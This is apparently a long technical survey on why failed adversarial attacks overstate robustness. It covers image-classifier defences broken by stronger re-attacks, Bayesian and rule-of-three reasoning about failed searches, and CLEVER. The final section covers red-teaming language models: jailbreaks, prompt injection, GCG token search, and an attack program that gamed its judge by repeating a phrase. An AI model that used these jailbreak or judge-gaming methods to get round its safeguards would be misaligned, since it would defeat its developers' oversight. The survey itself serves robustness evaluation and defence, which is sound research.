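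Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, recall that Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation in 2016 by dividing the scores in this way. An attacker can also minimise the margin itself, whose gradient does not shrink as the margin grows. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use a ratio of score differences, which stays the same when every score is multiplied by a constant. On a CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% accuracy on unaltered images, their version of PGD lowered accuracy only to 79.7% when it maximised cross-entropy. It lowered accuracy to 41.2% when it used the ratio and targeted each wrong class in turn.

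Other defences contain a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slightly larger value gives the same row, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist. The designers reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the encoding combined with adversarial training. To attack this defence, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ran the real encoding forwards but computed gradients using a smooth approximation of it. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the network against a weak attack, which left it open to a stronger one.

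In another defence, each layer keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. This makes the margin jump over tiny distances, so the gradient at a point is informative only about the small plateau around it. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at every step. Accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 50% to 0.16%.

Randomness can also mislead a gradient search, because a gradient computed for one random choice may be wrong for the next. One ImageNet defence randomly resizes each image and pads it with zeros at random before classifying it. Its designers attacked a small, fixed set of choices and considered a larger attack "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over fresh random choices at each step, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if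 the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

Gradients can vanish or explode in very deep computations because backpropagation multiplies many factors together. A hundred factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.5 give about 4 × 10¹⁷. PixelDefend cleans an image before classification by using a generative model to move it closer to the training data, which involves running a network many times in a row. Its designers therefore dismissed an attack on the whole system as impractical. Athalye and colleagues computed gradients as if the cleaning step returned its input unchanged, and lowered accuracy from 46% to 9%.

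The attacks in "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" were less successful against Defense-GAN, which cleans images with a generative model, and succeeded on 45% of MNIST images. The paper also reports adversarial inputs that a perfect cleaning step would leave unchanged, so it attributes the remaining protection to imperfections in the cleaning.

### What the re-attacks found

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten methods they tested for detecting adversarial inputs, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. Athalye and colleagues then studied nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. The two that held up both used adversarial training, and one had a claimed accuracy of only 16%.

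Few defences published in 2017 had been tested against an adaptive attack, which uses knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues reported that nearly all new defences had been tested this way by 2020, but they still found stronger attacks against all thirteen they examined. The table gives some results from both studies, as percentages of images classified correctly under attack.

| Defence | Claimed | After re-attack | Re-attacked by |
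|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 30 | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8 | 0 | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 46 | 9 | Athalye and colleagues |
| Keeping only the largest values, with adversarial training | 50 | 0.16 | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Combining networks through an error-correcting code | 57 | under 5 | Tramèr and colleagues |
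| Several networks trained to differ from one another | 48.4 | 0 | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Blending the input with other images | 57 | 43.9 | Tramèr and colleagues |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | 55 | 37 | Tramèr and colleagues |

The smaller falls in the table can be misleading. The network used in the blending defence had a robust accuracy of 42.5% without blending, so the defence added almost nothing.

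Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and ran it on networks from many published defences. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

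Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 networks without random components. It was more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them, and more than thirty points lower for eight of those 13. For the remaining network, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had run PGD from 180 starting points with 200 steps each.

Of the 46 networks whose results appear in the main part of the paper, 35 lost less than ten percentage points of robust accuracy, and the median loss was about four. The other 11 lost between 11 and 64 points. Most of the original attacks had therefore measured average robustness roughly correctly, but about a quarter had badly overestimated it. The most robust networks used variations of adversarial training. Several networks presented as state of the art were less robust than the one Mądry and colleagues had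 trained in 2017.

A standard attack package can also miss many adversarial inputs. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.5% on a network that kept only the largest values in each layer, while an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that used averaged gradients reduced it to 0.16% on a network with the same defence. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

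### Weak searches and wrong objectives

An attack can fail even when the network's gradients are good. The defence that trained several networks to differ from one another had no obvious mechanism for masking gradients, but its designers had run PGD and two similar attacks for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages, keeping ε at 0.01.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy (%) |
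|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three random starts per image | 7 |
| An attack that starts from a misclassified image | 5 |
| Several repeats of that attack | 0 |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference, so the search appeared to have converged. A developer who stopped there would have reported that 10% of the images withstood a converged attack, but each of those images had an adversarial input. The last attack in the table succeeded because it works in the opposite direction from PGD, starting at a distant image that the network already misclassifies and moving along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original.

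Even a perfect optimiser can miss adversarial inputs if it has the wrong objective. One of the thirteen defences trains a detector for each class and chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. It could raise all the scores equally without changing the network's answer, so even the global maximum of this objective might not be an adversarial input. Tramèr and colleagues instead maximised the difference between a wrong class's score and the highest score, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. They had expected this defence to withstand their attacks because its designers seemed to have done everything right.

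### Why PGD worked better on adversarially trained networks

Mądry and colleagues gave the best-known argument for trusting PGD on some networks. They ran it from many random starting points around MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. In each search the loss levelled off quickly, and the searches ended at many local maxima spread widely across the permitted region. These maxima were distinct, since the loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them, but they were almost equally high, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues confirmed that the heights were similar using 100,000 restarts.

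If projected gradient descent (PGD) reaches about the same loss from nearly every starting point, another gradient method is unlikely to find a much higher one. This is the reasoning behind the conjecture that a network that withstands PGD will also withstand other gradient attacks.

Later attacks have mostly supported the claims for adversarial training, which Athalye and colleagues could not disprove. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the 2017 CIFAR-10 network from 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of the MNIST network from 89.62% to 88.50%. About 6% of the CIFAR-10 images and about 1% of the MNIST images that the networks had classified correctly under earlier attacks therefore had adversarial inputs.

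Proofs provide stronger support for some networks. For a small adversarially trained network, Chiu and Zhang certified 76.2% of images, while 77.4% were still classified correctly under PGD. Croce and Hein report a closer match on an MNIST network trained to make proofs easier. Its designers had claimed 96.38% accuracy under attack and proved a lower limit of 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 93.96%, so no attack within the same limit on changes to the image can lower it by more than another 0.64 points.

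The restart experiment does not prove that PGD finds an adversarial input whenever one exists. Restarts reveal only the maxima that a reasonable share of starting points lead to. Suppose PGD reaches a higher maximum only from starts in which 20 particular pixels of an MNIST image all lie in the upper half of their range. About one random start in a million meets this condition, so 100,000 restarts would miss that maximum 91% of the time. The network would not be robust, but the conjecture could still be true, because other gradient attacks would probably miss the maximum too.

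A narrow spread of losses also doesn't show whether an individual image has an adversarial input. If every search ends with a margin between 0.02 and 0.10, a slightly better search could bring the margin below zero. Square Attack seems to have found such cases. It reduced the accuracy of the 2017 MNIST network to 88.56%, while each of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD reduced it only to 90.57%. Each version of PGD therefore missed adversarial inputs for at least 2% of the images. Square Attack also reduced the accuracy of all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested to below what the original papers had reported.

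These experiments also cover only particular networks, images and limits on changes to the images. The maxima may not be similar in a network with a different design, or when an attacker can change the image in another way.

### Signs of a failed attack

Some experiments can show that an attack has failed as an optimiser, even without a better attack. Athalye and colleagues compare pairs of attacks where one should always do at least as well as the other. Many gradient steps should beat a single step, and an attack that uses the weights should beat one that does not. If the weaker attack wins, the stronger one probably got stuck or received bad gradients. Random sampling should not find adversarial inputs where a gradient search finds none. Allowing larger changes to the image should make the attack succeed more often, and with no limit on the changes it should succeed on every image.

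Thermometer encoding failed one of these comparisons in its designers' own results. Their gradient attack left 80% accuracy, but adversarial inputs made for a different network left only 67%. The defence based on an error-correcting code still had nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, which is large enough to turn any image uniform grey. Its designers cited the falling accuracy as evidence that they had not masked gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found a numerically unstable series of logarithms and exponentials in the source code and removed it before attacking the network.

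In one evaluation, PGD succeeded on 8.5% of images with the cross-entropy objective and on over 32% with the margin objective, although their success rates usually differ by a few points at most. Tramèr and colleagues traced the gap to an unusual version of PGD that did not take the sign of the gradient. The gradient of cross-entropy can be below 10⁻⁵ when a network is confident and close to 1 when it is not, so the step size varied enormously.

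An attack that passes all these checks can still miss adversarial inputs. The defence with one detector per class gave few warning signs, but its designers attacked it using the wrong objective. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow published evaluation guidelines sometimes overestimated robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues applied similar checks to their own attack on the detectors. Doubling the number of steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They concluded that accuracy would probably not fall much further, given this result and the simplicity of both the defence and their attack. They acknowledged that their evidence was empirical, since nobody had certified the defence.

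### Attacks and leaderboards in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the lowest accuracy known from any attack, so every robust accuracy on it is provisional. By 2022 it covered more than 120 defended networks, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Researchers still use its networks to test new attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that adversarial training still withstands attacks in practice, but scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and does not protect against kinds of change absent from training.

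Recent work on attacks that change only a few pixels shows that adversarial training can itself produce misleading gradients. These attacks can set each chosen pixel to any legal value, so a single change can be large and the gradient may predict its effect badly. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares two such attacks. One is similar to PGD and follows the gradient, accepting every step. The other, the paper's new attack GRS, uses the gradient to choose which pixels to swap and what values to try, then runs the network and keeps the change only if the margin falls.

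The paper shows how much this acceptance rule can matter when the gradient contains no useful information. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are useful to the attacker. The attack may change 20 pixels and succeeds once these include ten useful ones. An attack that accepts every proposed swap succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. An attack that accepts only swaps that lower the margin needs about 300 steps on average, because it keeps every useful pixel it finds.

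The table gives the percentage of all images still classified correctly when the attacker could change 20 pixels, or 50 for ImageNet. The gradient column gives the result for the better of two PGD-like attacks, and the last column includes an image only if every attack failed.

| Network | Gradient attack | Random search | GRS | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against small changes to every pixel | 9.4 | 7.2 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
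| CIFAR-10, trained against few-pixel changes | 75.0 | 35.2 | 34.8 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against few-pixel changes with TRADES | 80.5 | 61.4 | 58.0 | 56.3 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 30.5 | 40.3 | 26.4 | 23.4 |

The two networks meant to resist few-pixel changes had been trained with the PGD-like attack. A developer who tested the first network with the same attack would have reported 75% robust accuracy, more than twice the true figure. On both networks, the effects predicted from the gradient were negatively correlated with the real effects of adding a pixel. Random search, which ignores the gradient, did much better on these two networks but worse on the ImageNet network.

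The standard package for this kind of attack combines two PGD-like searches with random search. Across all CIFAR-10 tests, GRS succeeded in 455 cases where the package failed, and the package succeeded in 263 where GRS failed. Even the strongest available attacks therefore miss adversarial inputs that another known attack can find. When GRS accepted every suggested change without checking it first, it left 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more of the images unbroken.

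### Which defences get re-attacked

Researchers do not choose defences for re-attack at random, so the share they break does not estimate how often published defences fail. Tramèr and colleagues looked for defences from major conferences that each illustrated a different idea, and dropped any that they expected to fail in the same way as another. At least one defence interested them because it deliberately masked gradients. They published results for all thirteen defences they had chosen at the start, so they did not hide any failures to break a defence.

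Athalye and colleagues came closer to a complete sample. They examined every ICLR 2018 defence that was presented, without proof, as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the nine failed at least partly, although the creators of one said they had not meant it as a defence. The sample covers only one conference in one year, and nine cases are too few to give a precise rate.

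Croce and Hein's sample depended on other researchers' cooperation. Several did not reply to requests for their networks or could not supply them, and nobody knows whether their defences were weaker than the rest. Many of the networks Croce and Hein did obtain were variations on adversarial training, so their results are not 49 independent tests of whether published claims hold up. The published record may also be skewed, since a successful attack is probably easier to publish than a failed one.

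The defences that survived also differ in how hard people have tried to break them. Adversarial training became the standard defence. Many groups have attacked it since 2017, and they had reason to publish if they succeeded. A less prominent defence may have kept its original accuracy figure only because nobody has attacked it again.

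## How much a failed search should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a failed search should lower the probability that an adversarial input exists. Let p be that probability before the search. Let d be the detection rate, here the chance that the search would find an adversarial input if there were one. A failed search either missed an adversarial input, which has probability p(1 − d), or had none to find, which has probability 1 − p. After the failure, the probability that an adversarial input exists is therefore

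p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

The formula has no term for false alarms, since running the network exposes them.

Suppose a developer starts with a 50% probability that a network has an adversarial input. The text attack ARCA solved 11% of the planted cases on GPT-2, and a failed search with that detection rate lowers the probability only to 47%. A detection rate of 90% would lower it to 9%. The table gives the results for other starting probabilities.

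| Detection rate | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 9.0% | 47% | 89% |
| 57% | 4.6% | 30% | 79% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% | 47% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

The formula agrees with the counts from exact verifiers. For the MNIST network tested at ε = 0.4, a starting probability of 31% and a detection rate of 57% give 16%, which is the share of images that had an adversarial input among those where PGD found none.

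The developer cannot work out d from the record of a failed search, as the one-input example shows: the networks with and without the spike produced identical records. The developer has to estimate d from other cases, such as networks that a verifier has solved or networks with planted inputs, and judge whether the new network resembles those networks.

Uncertainty about d also makes repeated searches less useful. Suppose the developer starts with a 50% probability that an adversarial input exists and thinks d is equally likely to be 11% or 90%. If d were known to be 50.5%, the average of the two, ten independent failed searches would lower that probability to below 0.1%. Because d is uncertain, they lower it only to 13%. If an adversarial input exists and d is 11%, all ten searches still have about a 31% chance of failing.

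The search may also be unable to find the kind of adversarial input the network has, for instance because the network masks its gradients. If the developer gives this a 10% chance, repeating the search can never bring the probability that an adversarial input exists below 9%. Only a different kind of search, or a proof, can lower it further.

### What restarts can establish

For random restarts, d depends on the share b of starting points that lead to an adversarial input. The probability that n independent restarts all fail is (1 − b)ⁿ. With b = 5%, 59 restarts have a 95% chance of finding an adversarial input.

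That share can shrink very quickly as the number of inputs grows. In the ten-input spike example, a start must fall within the right 5% in every coordinate, so the share is about 10⁻¹³. A 95% chance of success then requires about 30 trillion restarts, which would take nearly a thousand years at a thousand per second.

Statisticians use the same calculation in reverse to put an upper limit on b. If b were above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the chance of all n restarts failing would be less than 5%. This limit is close to 3/n, so the result is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 failed restarts, one can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of starting points lead to an adversarial input.

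The rule does not determine whether b is zero. A small b also does not mean that the basin of attraction is narrow in any one direction. Suppose a search succeeds exactly when each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels starts within a particular 99% of its permitted range. Only 0.04% of random starts satisfy all 784 conditions, so 1,000 restarts would all fail about 68% of the time.

### Estimating how many minima are left

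A failed multistart search (one that repeats a local search from random points) provides some information about what it missed. If the searches keep returning to the same few minima, there are probably few others with large basins. If nearly every search ends at a new minimum, most of the minima are probably still unseen.

Boender and Rinnooy Kan (1987), in *Bayesian stopping rules for multistart global optimization methods*, turned this idea into formulas. They assume that the probability of a search ending at a given minimum equals that minimum's share of the starting points. The shares and the number of minima are unknown, so they use a prior that treats every number of minima as equally likely and, for a given number, every way of dividing the starting points among them as equally likely.

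If n searches have found w different minima, the expected total number of minima is

w(n − 1) / (n − w − 2).

The probability that the next search finds a new minimum is w(w + 1) / (n(n − 1)). The probability that the searches have already found every minimum is the product of (n − 1 − i)/(n − 1 + i) for i from 1 to w. All three formulas depend only on n and w, not on how often each minimum turned up. The table applies them to 100 searches.

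| Different minima found | Expected total | Chance that the next search finds a new one | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.02% | 98% |
| 5 | 5.3 | 0.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 11.3 | 1.1% | 33% |
| 50 | 103 | 26% | almost 0 |

With ten minima found, another search would probably find nothing new, but there is still a two-thirds chance that at least one minimum remains undiscovered. Readers would get very different impressions of the same failed attack depending on which probability a report gave.

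The simplest rule is to stop when the expected total number of minima, rounded to a whole number, equals the number found. If every search ends at the same point, the rule stops after eight searches. If the searches find ten minima, it stops after 233. Boender and Rinnooy Kan also derive rules that weigh the effort of another search against a penalty for stopping too early. They tested four such rules on seven standard functions with between two and ten minima. Finding each further minimum took roughly twice as many searches as before. On the function with ten minima, only the strictest rule ran long enough to find one that the others missed, and it then continued for twice as long as necessary.

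The prior has a large effect on these results. Take a network with ten inputs between −1 and 1 and the margin

h(x) = 1 + 0.02(x₁ + … + x₁₀) − 30 · min(t(x₁), …, t(x₁₀)),

where t is the same tent as before. The margin is −0.33 where every input equals 0.85. A search can get there only if all ten inputs start above 0.80, which happens for one random start in ten billion. One hundred searches will therefore almost certainly all end at the opposite corner, with a margin of 0.8, and the formula will give a 98% chance that no other minimum exists.

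The 98% comes from a prior that makes a basin containing only one ten-billionth of the starting points extremely unlikely. If there were two minima and every division of the starting points between them were equally likely, the probability that 100 searches all end at the same one would be only 2/101, or about 2%. This prior may be reasonable for a function that nobody has tampered with, but adversarial training removes the adversarial inputs that PGD finds easily, so those that remain may well have small basins. Boender and Rinnooy Kan say that their prior is inappropriate for a user with specific information about the minima, and that multistart can never guarantee that it has found the global minimum.

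Large networks can also have too many minima for the method to be reassuring. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD's restarts ended at many distinct points. If 1,000 searches ended at 900 different minima, the formula would give an 81% chance that the next search would end at a new one.

Later stopping rules use other signs that a search is complete. *Stopping Rules for Box-Constrained Stochastic Global Optimization* (2007) presents three. One estimates how much of the region the searches have covered, and another compares observed quantities with the values they should approach as the number of searches grows.

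### Estimating the steepest slope

The distance to the nearest adversarial input is at least the margin divided by the steepest slope nearby. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) estimates that slope by sampling. Its score, CLEVER, can be computed without running an attack and works on networks far too large for exact verifiers.

CLEVER samples 500 batches of 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 of the image, computes the length of the margin's gradient at each point, and keeps the largest value in each batch. The steepest slope in the region is probably larger than any of these 500 values, so CLEVER extrapolates using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the distribution of the rescaled maxima converges as the batches grow, the limit must belong to one of three families. Weng and colleagues fit the reverse Weibull family, which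 has a highest possible value, and use this value as their estimate of the steepest slope. The score is the margin divided by this estimate, capped at 5.

For nearly all images, a statistical test found no significant mismatch between the fitted distribution and the sampled maxima. The scores were usually below the distances at which attacks had found adversarial inputs, as a lower bound must be. On one MNIST network, for example, the average score was 0.72, and the Carlini–Wagner attack found adversarial inputs at an average distance of 1.50.

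In a test on 100 ImageNet photographs, the attack targeted the class to which each network gave the lowest probability. It found an adversarial input at a distance smaller than the score for 25% of the images on Inception-v3, and for 4% on ResNet-50 and MobileNet. Weng and colleagues point out that the differences between these distances and the scores were fairly small. Still, each of these scores was wrong as a lower bound, and others may have been too, since the attack does not always find the nearest adversarial input.

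The good statistical fit does not rule out a steep region that the samples missed. If CLEVER drew its 512,000 samples from the region in the ten-input spike example, the chance that any of them landed in the steep cube would be about one in 20 million. The sampled slopes, and any curve fitted to them, would almost certainly be the same as without the spike.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a simple example of this failure. It adds a step to an undefended network that rounds each input pixel to one of 255 levels per unit of brightness. This barely changes an ordinary image, so the network is about as easy to fool as before. But the rounding function is flat between its jumps, so the gradient is zero at randomly sampled points, and CLEVER gives the network a high robustness score.

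CLEVER is meant only for functions whose slope is bounded, which rules out functions with jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. If the ramps take up a trillionth of each pixel's range, there is a more than 99.9% chance that 512,000 random MNIST images all miss every ramp. He objected more generally that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and he pointed out that sigmoid units can saturate until the computer rounds their gradients to zero, which CLEVER does not warn about.

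Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is for designers who know how their network works. Such a designer can compute gradients as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged, as Athalye and colleagues did when they attacked PixelDefend. Weng and colleagues tested this on an ImageNet network with a rounding step that kept only eight levels per colour. The average score for the easiest wrong class to reach was 0.102, compared with 0.142 without rounding, so the masked gradients no longer raised the score.

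This solves the problem for a masking step that the designer knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that an informed user might correct for such a step, but he was concerned that others would go unnoticed. Weng and colleagues also argued that CLEVER avoids saturation because it reads the scores before the network converts them into probabilities. That helps with defensive distillation, where the final conversion saturates, but it would not help with saturated units inside the network.

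They also introduced a second-order score, which uses the gradient at the image and an estimate of the largest curvature nearby. The formula is essentially the curvature bound described earlier, but the score estimates the curvature from samples, while Singla and Feizi calculate a valid limit on it from the weights. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the two scores averaged 0.024 and 0.026 for the easiest wrong class, and the attack needed 0.101. The second-order score still has the weakness of sampling, since random samples can miss a small region of high curvature as easily as a steep one.

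### A small probability is different from absence

Random sampling is better suited to estimating how often a network fails on random inputs. Plain sampling is impractical when failures are rare, because it takes about a trillion samples to observe one failure that has a probability of 10⁻¹².

Webb and colleagues avoid this with multi-level splitting, a technique from 1951 that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It sets a descending series of thresholds for the margin, ending at zero. The first stage estimates how often a random input falls below the first threshold. Each later stage starts from the samples that fell below the previous threshold and estimates how often such inputs also fall below the next. Multiplying these estimates gives an estimate of the probability of failure. If there are twelve thresholds and a tenth of the inputs pass at each stage, the product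 is 10⁻¹². A thousand samples per stage can give a reasonable estimate, although spreading the samples out at each stage takes further runs of the network.

The method works only if its intermediate thresholds lead the samples towards the failures. In the sloped ten-input network above, most inputs with margins just below 1 are on the side away from the spike, and lower thresholds push the samples further into the wrong corner. The samples would almost certainly never reach a margin of zero, so the result would be another failed search.

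Even an accurate estimate of the failure probability applies only to random inputs. Suppose sensor noise makes a camera system fail with probability 10⁻¹² per image. At 30 images a second, the system would run for about a thousand years on average before failing, which may be good enough if noise is the only concern. But when multi-level splitting gives a positive estimate, its last stage has found actual adversarial inputs by moving through lower and lower margins, and an attacker may be able to find them the same way.

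If a language model gives no dangerous replies to 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 on the rate of dangerous replies to prompts of that kind. A service that answers a billion such prompts could still give up to 300,000 dangerous replies. The limit does not apply to users who choose their prompts to get a dangerous reply.

### What would make a failed search conclusive

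Gokavarapu and colleagues state the general problem as a proposition in their paper of February 2026. For any number of samples N, there are models that violate the property but that an attack declares safe with probability arbitrarily close to 1. They prove this with a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that violates the property only on a set of length s. N independent uniform samples all miss this set with probability (1 − s)ᴺ. With a million samples, a violating set of length 10⁻⁸ goes undetected 99% of the time.

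The proposition also covers attacks that use earlier results to choose the next point, but the proof deals only with independent samples. The earlier argument about hiding a spike in one of many small cubes proves the remaining case.

A failed search would justify concluding that a region contains no adversarial inputs if any set of such inputs had a known minimum size, or if the search provably covered the whole region. For example, if any such set had to fill at least 1% of the region, 299 random samples would all miss it less than 5% of the time, so a failed search would be a probabilistic certificate.

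A limit on the margin's slope gives such a minimum size, but only for violations of a certain depth. Suppose the margin falls to −1 at some point and changes by at most 10 times the largest change in any input. Every permitted point within 0.1 of that point must also violate the property. With ten inputs between −1 and 1, these points may fill only a ten-billionth of the region, or less near its edge. Ruling out a violation of this depth with 95% confidence would therefore take at least 30 billion random samples. Shallower violations could fill an even smaller part of the region.

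In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026), Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work out a covering condition for attacks that reword a text. They study a classifier that labels financial news as positive, negative or neutral. They permit a reworded sentence if a second model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers, places it within a fixed distance of the original.

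Their condition requires enough tested rewordings that every point in a region slightly smaller than the permitted one has a tested rewording nearby. They also assume that the classifier's score changes linearly with small changes of wording. If the gaps are at most a tenth of the permitted distance and no tested rewording changes the label, then no rewording within 80% of that distance changes it. Like the slope limit used elsewhere, the linear assumption prevents the score from changing abruptly between tested points.

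Dense coverage is impractical, however, because the number of rewordings required grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the sentence can change. With 32 such ways, the smallest number in the main experiments, gaps of a tenth would require around 10³² rewordings. The generator that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari used gave a median of 35 usable ones per sentence. Under the linear assumption, one could instead test a few points along the direction that changes the score fastest. This search needs little compute, but its failure is only as informative as the linear approximation is accurate. In the spike example, the approximation at 0 was badly wrong at 0.85.

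Even without coverage, the rule of three gives an upper bound on how often the particular search succeeds. If the search were run on 190 independently chosen sentences, the number in Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's main experiments, and never changed a label, we could say with 95% confidence that it would succeed on at most 1.6% of similar sentences. They emphasise that this bound applies to the search procedure, and that a better attack might succeed on many more.

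They therefore propose that researchers report every failed attack together with the search procedure that produced it, and not present the failure as evidence that no attack would work. For an image classifier, this would mean stating the objective, the number and size of the steps, and how the starting points were chosen. Readers need these details to choose d in Bayes' rule, because the details let another researcher run the same search on networks with known adversarial inputs and measure its detection rate.

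## Failed attacks as evidence in red-teaming of language models

The details of a failed search matter even more when the model under attack produces text. Developers of language models call such searches red-teaming. People, often working with attack programs, try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness before anybody exploits it. Some look for jailbreaks, which let users get help that the developer has forbidden, such as help with making a weapon. Others look for prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page and a model reading it for a user follows them.

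### What changes when the input is text

An attack on an image classifier searches a box around one photograph, and the sign of the margin shows whether the attack succeeded. Language models have no natural equivalent of the box, because an attacker can write anything that fits in the prompt and a jailbreak need not resemble an ordinary request. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of just 20 GPT-2 tokens. Instead, testers usually fix a list of forbidden requests and let the attacker choose the wording. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tests two models from Anthropic, using 7,826 requests in ten categories and four families of automated attack.

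Red-teaming a language model gives no exact margin, because a person or another model has to judge whether a reply is harmful. If the judge rates replies from 0 to 1 and 0.5 counts as a failure, one can define the margin as 0.5 minus the rating, but an attack can then lower the margin by fooling the judge. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe an attack program that learned to raise its score by repeating one phrase many times. This revealed nothing about the defence, so they checked every reported success by hand.

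People can also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Soon after Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it. As Kovacs reported in the trade publication SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general information from public sources.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can be refused once and get a forbidden answer the next time. A prompt that works 1% of the time will probably fail on a single try, but it has an 87% chance of working at least once in 200 independent tries. Developers don't all count attempts the same way. VentureBeat compared two system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, and found that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 gave success rates over campaigns of 200 attempts,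 while OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reported resistance to attempted jailbreaks.

An attacker can also spread a request over a long conversation, in which each reply becomes part of the next input. Most commercial models have filters that block suspicious prompts or replies, and users who trigger them too often may lose their accounts. A failed attack may therefore show only that a filter worked.

### Gradient search over tokens

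A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and all later computation starts from these numbers. Backpropagation gives the gradient g of the margin with respect to the embedding at one position in the prompt. If token a has embedding eₐ and token b has embedding e_b, replacing a with b changes the margin by approximately

gᵀ(e_b − eₐ).

This estimate is reliable only if the margin is nearly linear between the two embeddings. PGD can use shorter steps until the margin is nearly linear over each one, but a token swap has a fixed length, and the slope can change completely over that distance.

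For example, suppose that embeddings are single numbers and that the margin at embedding u is h(u) = 1 − 0.5u + 2u³. The vocabulary has three tokens, and the prompt currently contains token A, where the slope of h is −0.5.

| Token | Embedding | Margin predicted from A | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| C | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Following the gradient leads towards B, which makes the margin worse, and away from C, the only violation. Gradient descent on u itself also fails, stopping at a local minimum at u = 0.29 with a margin of 0.90. No token has that embedding, so the attacker has to round to the nearest one, A.

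GCG, the attack that succeeded against Vicuna, therefore tests candidate swaps chosen using the gradient before accepting one. According to Nasr and colleagues, its standard setting optimises 20 tokens over 500 steps, with 512 queries per step. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about a million ways to change one of those tokens, so each step tests about 0.05% of them. If none of the 512 lowers the loss, another single swap still might, as might one of the roughly 480 billion ways to change two tokens at once.

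Some attacks skip the rounding and search directly over embeddings. Real prompts of a given length are only some of the points in this continuous space, so a proof that the margin is positive throughout the space would cover all of them, but a failed search does not prove this.

An adversarial embedding found by search may not correspond to a real prompt. For example, suppose two tokens have embeddings 0 and 1, and the margin at embedding u is 1 − 6u(1 − u). Both tokens have a margin of 1, but the margin halfway between them is −0.5. Similarly, the images that made multimodal models produce toxic text may not correspond to any text prompt. The lack of a matching prompt matters less for models with public weights, because anyone running one can feed it arbitrary embeddings.

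### Twelve defences under stronger attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, applied the lesson of the broken image defences to language models. A team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked twelve published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested their defences with either a fixed list of old attack prompts or an automated attack with a small budget.

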